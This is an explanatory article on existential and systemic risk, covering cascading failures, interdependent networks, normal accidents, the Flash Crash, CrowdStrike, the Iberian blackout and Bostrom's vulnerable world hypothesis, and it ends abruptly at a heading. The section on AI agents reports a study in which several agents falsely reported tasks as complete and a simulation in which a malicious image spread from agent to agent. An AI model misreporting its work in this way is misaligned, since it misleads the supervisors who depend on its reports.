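# Existential risk from interacting technologies and social systems, and how to coordinate against it

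## What makes a risk systemic

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers began by studying single dangers, such as nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid or a badly designed artificial intelligence (AI). Over the past decade, more of them have argued that considering each danger separately misses much of the risk, because technologies, markets and governments depend on one another. A failure in one place can spread through those connections, and competition can push careful people into dangerous choices. The blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 is a small, well-documented example of how failures spread.

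On 23 March of that year the *Ever Given*, a container ship 400 metres long, ran aground in the Suez Canal and closed it for six days. More than 350 ships queued, by the count in *Global marine biosecurity and ship lay-ups*; the online textbook Port Economics, Management and Policy, in *Blockage of the Suez Canal, March 2021*, puts the number above 430. Each extra day tied up another 0.5% of the world's shipping capacity. A ship in a queue can't collect its next cargo, so the trouble soon reached ports a long way from Egypt. UNCTAD, in *Event: Operational accident/Canal obstruction, 2021*, describes three more months of congestion in Europe, mostly at Rotterdam and Antwerp, and longer delays for semiconductors. (UNCTAD is the United Nations body for trade and development.)

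Estimates of the cost of blocking the Suez Canal vary widely. The insurer Allianz, in *The Suez canal ship is not the only thing clogging global trade*, estimated that each day could cost global trade $6–10 billion, while UNCTAD repeats that figure as a weekly cost. A computer model in *Modeling the dynamic impacts of maritime network blockage* puts global losses at about $137 billion, three quarters of it in India. That total is well above the $92.7 billion of cargo on the delayed ships. *Economic Impacts of the blockage of the Suez Canal* (Gokan, Kumagai and colleagues, 2024) estimates the annual net cost of a blockage at $79.6 billion, or 0.1% of world output, after gains in some places offset most of the losses in others. These estimates measure different things, but their spread suggests that knock-on effects are hard to price.

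None of this was a catastrophe. *Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* (Verschuur, Lumma and Hall, 2025) covers 24 narrow passages and all the main causes of closure, from cyclones to war, and estimates expected losses of $10.7 billion a year, about 0.04% of global trade. Suez shows that a local event can do damage far away, but not whether this can happen on a scale that kills hundreds of millions of people, which is a much harder question.

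### Catastrophe, hazard and vulnerability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A risk can therefore be existential without causing extinction, as long as the damage is permanent. Bostrom excluded a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan because humanity could recover from either. A later version of the definition, quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) at Oxford, refers to the potential for "desirable future development", which makes it plain that the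 concept depends on a judgement about what sort of future is worth having.

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of loss of life and well-being on a global scale. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt et al., 2025) treats existential risk as part of this category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the same 10% threshold but reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that allow eventual recovery, so no risk is both catastrophic and existential. The inclusive definition is more practical because nobody can know in advance whether civilisation would recover from a collapse.

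A hazard is the event or process that can directly cause harm, such as a war, a pathogen or a failing AI system. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces. In the Suez case, the hazard was a grounded ship, and the vulnerability came from the narrow channel and the lack of a good way round it. The Taiwan Strait carries more maritime trade by value than Suez (about 20% against roughly 15%), but Verschuur and colleagues expect disruptions there to cause only minor economic losses because ships can bypass the strait cheaply.

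### Complex systems and the ball in the valley

A jet engine is complicated, but an engineer who knows what each part does can predict what the whole will do. An economy is complex because its parts adapt to one another and produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts alone. Simon Fraser University's *Simple Distinctions* adds that a set of instructions can control a complicated system, while no single entity controls a complex one. Kreienkamp and Pegram (2020), in *Governing Complexity*, think that global governance fails partly because it mistakes complex risks for complicated ones.

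Much of the behaviour of complex systems comes from feedback, in which a system's state affects how that state changes. Destabilising feedback enlarges a change. When food prices jump, for instance, governments restrict exports to protect their own consumers, which usually pushes prices up further. Stabilising feedback damps a change. Mathematicians call these positive and negative feedback, but the terms are misleading because either kind can be good or bad. The subsidies and lobbying that keep a fossil-fuel economy in place, for example, are stabilising but harmful.

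The standard picture of all this is a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position stands for the state of the system, and the slope under it for the direction and speed of change. A valley is a condition to which the system returns after a knock, and a ridge separates one valley from the next. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, gives a simple equation with this behaviour:

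dx/dt = μ + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and μ is a background condition, such as the climate around a forest. When μ is zero, there are valleys at x = −1 and x = 1 and a ridge at 0, so a ball in the left valley needs a push of more than 1 to escape. Raising μ to 0.3 moves the left valley and the ridge towards each other, to about −0.79 and −0.34, so a push of about 0.45 is enough. When μ reaches about 0.385, they meet, the left valley vanishes, and the ball rolls to the right without a push.

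Lowering μ to its old value doesn't bring the ball back, because it is now in the right-hand valley, which remains until μ falls below about −0.385. Some lakes behave this way. Once phosphorus has turned a lake murky, cutting the inflow to its earlier level isn't enough to clear the water. There may be some warning before such a shift, because recovery from small disturbances slows as a valley flattens.

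The picture helps to explain why a long period of calm may be poor evidence of safety. Slow changes can wear down a system's resilience, its capacity to absorb a disturbance, reorganise and keep its essential functions, while its visible state hardly changes. But the ball in the picture has no momentum. *Climbing Escher's stairs* (Rodríguez-Sánchez, van Nes and Scheffer, 2020) compares it to a marble in a very viscous fluid. More seriously, most systems with two or more variables have no such landscape. A system with variables x and y has one only if the effect of y on the rate of change of x equals the effect of x on the rate of change of y. Predators and prey don't meet this condition, since more foxes mean fewer rabbits while more rabbits mean more foxes. A system that cycles would need a surface on which a marble rolls downhill for ever and ends where it started, like the impossible staircase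 in M. C. Escher's prints.

Meyer also points out that steep valley walls help a system recover but don't make it harder to disturb. For example, the traits that protect a plant from fire differ from those that help it regrow. And a society has thousands of variables, along with people who study the landscape and try to reshape it. Nobody has measured the valley that civilisation sits in, so although the picture helps us think about catastrophe, we can't use it to estimate the probability of one.

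### Four ingredients of a catastrophe

Constantin Arnscheidt of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and his colleagues use the ball and valley in the fullest recent attempt to explain how systems contribute to global catastrophic risk. They mainly criticize lists of "existential risks" that are really lists of hazards. They add two more ingredients to hazard and vulnerability.

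Amplification is the process by which a system makes the damage much larger than a hazard's direct impact. Unlike vulnerability, which a dry forest has all summer, amplification begins only when a hazard strikes, such as a dropped match. In the landscape picture, the hazard pushes the ball over a ridge and the system's feedbacks carry it down the other side, though Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that amplification can happen without a ridge, as when two disasters coincide and do more harm together than they would separately. They expect amplification to matter in nearly every global catastrophe. On their account, a nuclear war could kill the most people through the cooling and famine that follow it, and climate change could kill more people through conflict, hunger and displacement than through heat.

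The other addition is latent risk, which is created now but becomes active only if the world enters a certain later state. For example, a society that has burned its easily reached coal and oil may find it much harder to industrialise again after a collapse.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that most of the serious hazards now arise inside the global system, the worldwide web of economic, political, social and cultural relations. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions come from outside it, but people create climate change, nuclear arsenals, engineered pathogens and advanced AI, either on purpose or as a by-product of something else they want. Relatively few people do so directly. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, 78 fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and a handful of companies lead in AI. Arnscheidt and colleagues think it is partly right to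 blame these actors, but they also point to the conditions the actors operate in, where creating the risk benefits them, or seems to, and institutions haven't removed the incentive. Selection favours behaviour that helps individual firms and states succeed, which isn't necessarily good for the system as a whole.

The claim that hazards come from the system itself is hardly controversial. Bostrom had already written in 2002 that, comets and asteroids aside, there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century. Arnscheidt and colleagues make the bolder claim that vulnerability also comes from the system. They suggest that it is rising because the world has become more connected, has lost diversity (in staple crops, for example), and relies on technology that no single person understands. They borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying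 them together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

They acknowledge that connection also protects people. A region with a failed harvest can buy grain from elsewhere, so connection prevents many small disasters while making a large one possible. The doubling of air passengers from two billion in 2000 to four billion in 2019 shows that connections have multiplied, but not how likely a large disaster is. The paper is a synthesis with no new data, and they say their scheme is not a complete causal model. They also worry that talk of "the system" can hide who did what.

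### Accident, misuse and structure

A parallel argument in AI policy began with a short article by two political scientists, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse happens when someone uses AI unethically, for instance by making deepfakes (realistic synthetic video or audio) to disrupt politics. Both categories direct attention to the final cause of the harm, either the faulty machine or the bad actor.

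Structural risk arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations between actors, without an accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A state feels safe from a first strike as long as some of its own missiles would survive to hit back. If AI became so much better at sifting sensor data that a rival could track submarines and mobile launchers that used to be safe, even a state with purely defensive aims would have a reason to escalate in a crisis before it lost its weapons. The resulting war might be fought without AI, and every AI system might have worked as its designers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen". As a precedent, they cite the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, though historians still dispute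 how much that contributed to the First World War.

The distinction depends on whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If not, they suggest treating the case like an avalanche and asking how the slope got so steep, since something was going to set it off.

Real cases rarely fit a single category of risk. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and early commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars. The company's new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit at the time. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author discuss such cases and conclude that structure is best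 understood as a perspective one can take on any risk. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular danger.

Some critics dislike the whole vocabulary. A reply to Whittlestone's post objects that the Uber engineers decided to put looking good ahead of safety, and that "accident" is too kind a word for it. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah answers that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thinks "structural" is the word that excuses everyone. Both have a point, and the legal scale, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to pure accident, is better for assigning blame than any of the three labels. It is less useful in the deterrence case, where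 there may be nobody to blame.

### Systemic risk, polycrisis, metacrisis

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails through the connections between its parts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) compares definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the complexity sciences and finds common features: the harm reaches a large portion of the system, can exceed the sum of the individual harms, and spreads in ways that are hard to predict. Many writers use the term more loosely. Verschuur and colleagues apply it to any economic loss that countries suffer when a strait is closed. Grey and Segerie apply it to nearly every unintended social effect of AI, from mass unemployment to the erosion of shared facts, which brings it close to structural risk. It is useful to distinguish the two because structural risk arises from incentives and can exist before anything fails,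 as in an arms race, whereas a bank run is systemic whatever the bankers' incentives were.

A polycrisis is a group of crises whose causal links make them do more harm together than they would separately. Crises can be linked in this way without sharing a cause, but proponents of the metacrisis thesis argue that the main global risks do share a few underlying causes, which they call generator functions.

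These terms come from two bodies of research that for a long time had little to do with each other. One grew out of the fear of extinction. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, traces it from the atomic scientists' warnings after 1945 and the anti-nuclear movement to Bostrom's 2002 paper and a 2008 volume he edited with Milan Ćirković, which brought "global catastrophic risk" into use. The paper counts about ten publications in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. Early work assessed one hazard at a time, an approach set out most clearly in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Critics then began to separate hazard from exposure and vulnerability, a practice they took from disaster research.

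The other line of research studied how systems persist or collapse. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling set out the idea of resilience in his work on ecosystems that can settle into more than one stable state. Researchers studying industrial accidents and finance asked how small failures spread, and by the 2010s Thomas Homer-Dixon, Dirk Helbing and others were applying similar ideas to the world as a whole. This work explains mechanisms well, but it has mostly concerned disasters far short of the 10% mark. Apart from climate change, it has rarely addressed the hazards that worry the extinction researchers most.

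CSER describes the exchange between the two fields as limited, with research on systemic risk engaging "only rarely with worst-case outcomes". The group of people trying to connect them is still small. Arnscheidt, for example, co-wrote both Jehn's review and the 2025 framework, and has also written on the subject with Homer-Dixon.

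## Cascading failure in connected systems

In a cascade, each failure helps to cause the next. The blockage of the Suez Canal started a mild one, in which late ships congested ports and the congestion delayed more ships. Most cascades die out, as that one did. The easiest way to see why some don't is to start with a system in which nothing spreads, then add connections.

### Fifty parts and their backups

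Suppose that a system works only while every one of its parts works, and that the parts fail independently of one another. The system survives if part 1 survives and part 2 survives and so on, so we multiply the chances of survival. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the probability that a system of N parts fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If a system has 50 parts and each independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all of them survive the year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. The chance that at least one part fails is therefore about 39.5%, even though each part is quite reliable.

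In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim illustrates this with farming. A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm also needs positioning satellites, chip factories and remote servers that help run the irrigation. Many farms now share these dependencies, so when the servers go down, the neighbour has the same problem.

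The usual remedy is to give each of the 50 parts a spare, which also fails 1% of the time. If a part and its spare fail independently, both fail only once in 10,000 times, and the system's chance of failure drops from 39.5% to about 0.5%. A second spare for each part lowers it to about 0.005%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each part's failures come from a cause that also disables its spares, such as a flood in the room they share or a bug in the software they all run. Each part still fails 1% of the time, but the chance of losing a part together with its spare is now about 0.11%, more than ten times what it was, and the system fails 5.3% of the time. A second spare for each part lowers this only to 4.9%, and further spares barely reduce it. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Manheim has a related worry that engineers build backups against the faults they expect and, to save money, build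 no more than the planned reliability requires, so there may be little to stop a fault that nobody foresaw.

The formula overestimates the chance of failure in systems that can work without some of their parts, as most can. It also leaves out the possibility of one failure causing another, which biases the estimate in the other direction.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the best-known model of how failures spread. Its example is a power grid and the computer network that controls it. The computers need electricity from the power stations, which need instructions from the computers.

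The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes and random links inside each. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to its own network's giant component, the one large cluster of connected nodes.

Suppose each node in network A and its partner in network B need each other to work. If some nodes in A fail at random, their partners in B fail too. The initial failures also cut off some of A's surviving nodes from its giant component, the largest connected group of nodes, so those nodes and their partners fail. The losses in B disconnect more nodes there, whose partners in A then fail. The failures go back and forth until a round adds no new ones or no working nodes remain.

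A little algebra shows why the end comes so suddenly. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and P the fraction still working when the cascade is over. A single random network obeys

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

where the bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the giant component. In the coupled pair a node needs such a link in both networks, so the bracket appears twice:

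P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

When P is very small, the right-hand side of the first equation is roughly pkP. The giant component can therefore persist at a very small size as long as pk is greater than 1, and it shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage increases. The right-hand side of the second equation is roughly pk²P², which is less than P when P is very small. A small working core therefore can't persist, so the core is either large or absent.

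The single network falls apart when p drops below 1/k, and the pair when p drops below 2.4554/k. If nodes have four links on average (k = 4), a single network keeps a giant component until random damage has removed 75% of its nodes, while the pair collapses at about 39%. Just below that threshold, about 31% of the pair's nodes still work after the cascade, but slightly more damage leaves none working.

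*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes simulations with 128,000 nodes in which the number of working nodes levels off for many rounds before it either holds or drops to zero. Someone watching the plateau couldn't tell which would happen. Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make a single network resistant to random damage, but in a coupled pair of networks a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

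When 80% of the nodes depend on the other network, the collapse is abrupt, but when only 10% do, the decline is gradual, much as in a single network. Emergency generators at some of the servers might therefore protect those servers and also make the failure of the whole system more gradual.

In the model, damage strikes at random, nodes either work fully or fail, and nobody repairs anything. Havlin and colleagues illustrate it with a map of Italy, which suffered a national blackout on 28 September 2003. The map shows a simulation in which each server is assigned to the nearest power station, and the loss of one station brings down more than half the system. Investigators for the European grid operators traced the actual blackout to a Swiss power line that discharged into a tree, after which neighbouring lines overloaded. The mathematics proves that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline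 into a sudden one, but it doesn't establish whether any real pair of networks is near the threshold where this happens.

### A hundred ladders

Connecting things can be dangerous, but people keep doing it, mostly because it works. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrowed the image of a hundred ladders tied together from *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019), which gives each ladder a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders stand separately, about ten fall, hardly ever more than twenty, and the chance that all hundred fall is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

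Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam don't say how likely the tied ladders are to fall. If the whole bundle falls one time in a hundred, tying the ladders together reduces the expected number of fallen ladders from ten to one, but raises the chance of losing every ladder from practically zero to 1%. Someone who tested the bundle once a day could easily go months without seeing it fall. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam warn that standard statistical methods can badly underestimate the chance of extreme events in systems like this.

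The same connections can help a system survive a small shock and make a large one worse, with banks, for example. Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10. If one of them loses 50 and bears it alone, it fails. If the ten share the loss equally, each loses 5 and they all survive. But if the loss is 150, sharing it costs each bank 15 and all ten fail, whereas only one would have failed without sharing. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved a more general version in 2015 for networks of loans between banks. They showed that dense connections make such a network as stable as possible against small shocks and as fragile as possible against large ones. Banks and regulators usually learn how large a shock the network can absorb only after a shock has exceeded that limit.

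### Normal accidents

These models don't include people. The sociologist Charles Perrow did include them in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was shut. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

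Perrow thought that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to fix a problem in one department before it affects others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected it to have a serious accident eventually, however good its staff. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

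Perrow argues that neither adding safety devices nor improving management solves the problem. Each device brings new parts and new interactions. Better management fails because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, which conflicts with the strict procedures and central control that tight coupling requires.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, among air-traffic controllers and at a nuclear plant. They found that decisions on a carrier follow rank in quiet periods, but when planes are landing, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can call off a landing. This looks like the combination of central and local control that Perrow had ruled out. The Berkeley group also credited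 constant training and overlapping checks for the organisations' safety records. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses in a case that should have favored the high-reliability researchers. The armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm, which also rang at other airfields. At one in Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway to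 stop them.

Adding a backup can create a new way for both systems to fail at once. The United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed near the base, and the conventional explosives in its bombs detonated without causing a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and the bomber together, which is what commanders expected a Soviet attack to look like.

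Sagan concluded that Perrow had the better theory, partly because the organisations had often played down their near misses instead of learning from them. One can read the same history more favourably, since someone did reach the runway in time. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute because it gives no accident rate, so even a century without an accident would be compatible with it. Sagan did show that a clean record, even in a very careful organisation, can owe a good deal to luck.

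### A crash, a bad update and a blackout

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, as Hammond and colleagues (2025) recount in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. American regulators later found that an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and 15 minutes later most shares were trading near their earlier levels. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at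 absurd prices.

Later research cited by Hammond and colleagues concluded that high-frequency trading didn't cause the crash but made it worse. The programs could do this without malfunctioning, and no human trader could have worked out what was happening during the crash.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It referred to 21 inputs, but the software on their Windows computers supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included machines at hospitals, banks and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers could no longer start, so they couldn't download the correction, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and CrowdStrike's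 customers took about six days to bring 97% of the affected software back online.

The CrowdStrike failure was a common-cause failure, because millions of computers received the same bad file and none passed the fault to another. People often call it a cascade, but the cascade came afterwards, for example when Delta lost track of where its crews were.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was a cascade from the start. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose, and power plants disconnected automatically to protect their equipment. This reduced the power flowing through the lines, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. The final collapse took seconds and left nearly 60 million people in Spain and Portugal without electricity. ENTSO-E, the European network of grid operators, described it as the first blackout in Europe caused by a cascade of excess voltage. Engineers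 restarted the grid using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission network was working again shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning, less than 16 hours after the collapse.

Connection shows both of its faces here. It carried the failure across a border, and then it carried the power that ended it.

### Failures among AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as sending email or running code. Companies increasingly let agents work in teams and hand tasks to one another. Hammond and colleagues expect cascading failures among agents to be harder to contain than those among people, because agents are cheap to copy, act fast, and can connect to far more partners than a human can.

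The report by Hammond and colleagues includes a small experiment on how errors build up. They had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. Before the first rewrite, the model could answer about 96% of factual questions on the articles correctly. By the eighth, it could answer fewer than 60%. They also describe a simulation with up to a million agents, in which one malicious image passed from agent to agent. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only logarithmically with the number of agents, much as a number that doubles every round passes a million after 20 rounds.

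*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks such as financial analysis and software repair, holding the computing budget equal. It reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams in which a coordinating agent checked the work. These figures were estimated from execution logs and measure the extra work that poor coordination caused, rather than how often teams failed. The independent teams solved 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often. Error amplification also wasn't a significant predictor of performance after controlling for other features of the teams. The independent agents never communicated, so they couldn't have passed errors to one another, and their answers went into a joint product that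 nobody checked.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how errors spread among AI agents. The researchers built six kinds of team from three Qwen models, which are Chinese models with downloadable weights, and planted errors in question-answering tasks. An error in a single agent's input lowered the team's accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in material that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Most isolated errors did little harm to the final answer, but the agents were poor at correcting errors they had all read. The largest model scored best without planted errors, yet its teams still lost 21 to 33 points to a shared one.

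The layout of the team mattered too. With the same model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a team where the agents were linked in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked through rounds of feedback. The tests used quiz questions and the scores were low to begin with, so the exact numbers won't carry over to agents that run a business. The difference between shared and isolated errors probably matters more. Hammond and colleagues point out that a few companies supply the models on which most agents run, which gives all those agents the same weaknesses, so extra agents built on the same model may be poor backups for one another.

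Tests in more realistic surroundings are rarer. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting, some in friendly ways and some in hostile ones, with agents that had email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. The eleven case studies include unsafe practices that passed from one agent to another, and several agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Case studies can show that such failures happen, but not how often. The false reports are still worrying because they can mislead a human supervisor, as an indicator light misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

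Expert opinion roughly agrees with this. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, called systems of many agents "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right.

### What a catastrophic cascade would need

The systems in all these examples recovered. The market took minutes, the Iberian grid took hours, and most of the computers took days. None of the failures came close to killing 10% of humanity. A sceptic can fairly argue that these cases demonstrate resilience, and that people can often quickly reverse a failure that spreads quickly through software or switches, because little has physically broken.

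The quick recoveries should not reassure us too much, because a run of small failures is little evidence about the largest possible one. But that reasoning could justify any amount of alarm, so it is more useful to ask why the recoveries were so quick. In each case, something important was still working outside the failure. Spain could draw electricity from France and Morocco. More than 99% of the world's Windows computers never crashed in July 2024, and the technicians who repaired the rest had electricity and telephones. In 2010, investors with money were happy to buy cheap shares once the selling paused.

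A catastrophic cascade would have to remove that outside help or outlast it. Physical damage could make an outage last that long. A grid whose plants have only disconnected can restart within a day, but one that lost many large transformers at once could take far longer to recover, because manufacturers may need two years or more to deliver a replacement. Hospitals, waterworks and telephone masts have batteries and diesel for only hours or days. Once those run out, the mutual dependence in Buldyrev's model applies to repairs as well, because crews need fuel and telephones, and the people who supply both need electricity. The failure would also have to strike most regions together through a shared cause, or coincide with something like a war that stopped them from helping one another.

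Nobody has seen a cascade that met these conditions or knows how likely one is. But a fault could also lead to catastrophe without causing a long outage. In Sagan's cases, the fault was trivial and might have lasted only minutes. The danger was that someone would respond with nuclear weapons before finding out that it was a fault, and repairing the fault would not reverse the damage.

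## The vulnerable world and the fragile world

We can't infer from past near misses how large the worst disaster would be, so some researchers reason from how technology develops. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), worries that continued progress will sooner or later produce one terrible invention. Manheim, who proposed the fragile world hypothesis in 2020, thinks a long run of good inventions could also lead to disaster.

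### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which he puts down to luck rather than care. Nobody can put a ball back, because we can't un-invent things.

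His main illustration comes from nuclear physics. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't have known how hard it would be to make a bomb. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Governments couldn't have rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. In the more hopeful scenario, people flee the cities, live without glass or electricity, and face execution on the spot for owning the wrong materials. In the other, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

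How much damage such an invention does also depends on how people govern themselves. Bostrom describes today's world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has limited capacity for global governance, so it can't reliably solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake. People also have diverse motives. Many mostly pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

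The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of its semi-anarchic condition.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nuclear weapons are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly cause devastation with it. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, it has about 8,000 members. They wouldn't need to cooperate, since a few hundred of them each destroying a city would be enough. A technology that is harder to use can also be a Type-1 vulnerability if each use does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive,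 but if they could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Making such people rarer would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If there are 8,000 such people, the chance that they are enough is about 98%, and halving their number lowers it only to 90%. This is roughly the reasoning behind Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by 5 or 10%.

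His other examples don't require anyone to want a catastrophe. In "safe first strike", his Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the same danger in their warning about AI and deterrence. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so neither superpower could count on being able to hit back.

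In "worse global warming", the Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the same emissions might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, and people would have had the same reasons to burn coal. Bostrom guesses that half the world's population might take a destructive action of this kind to save less than 1% of their income.

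The last kind, Type 0, is an accident that nobody has reason to expect. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Manhattan Project physicists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most, and it yielded 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom reserves Type 0 for bad luck. If leaders knowingly take a risk because they fear that a rival will get there first, the problem is incentives, as in the first-strike case.

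### What Bostrom leaves open

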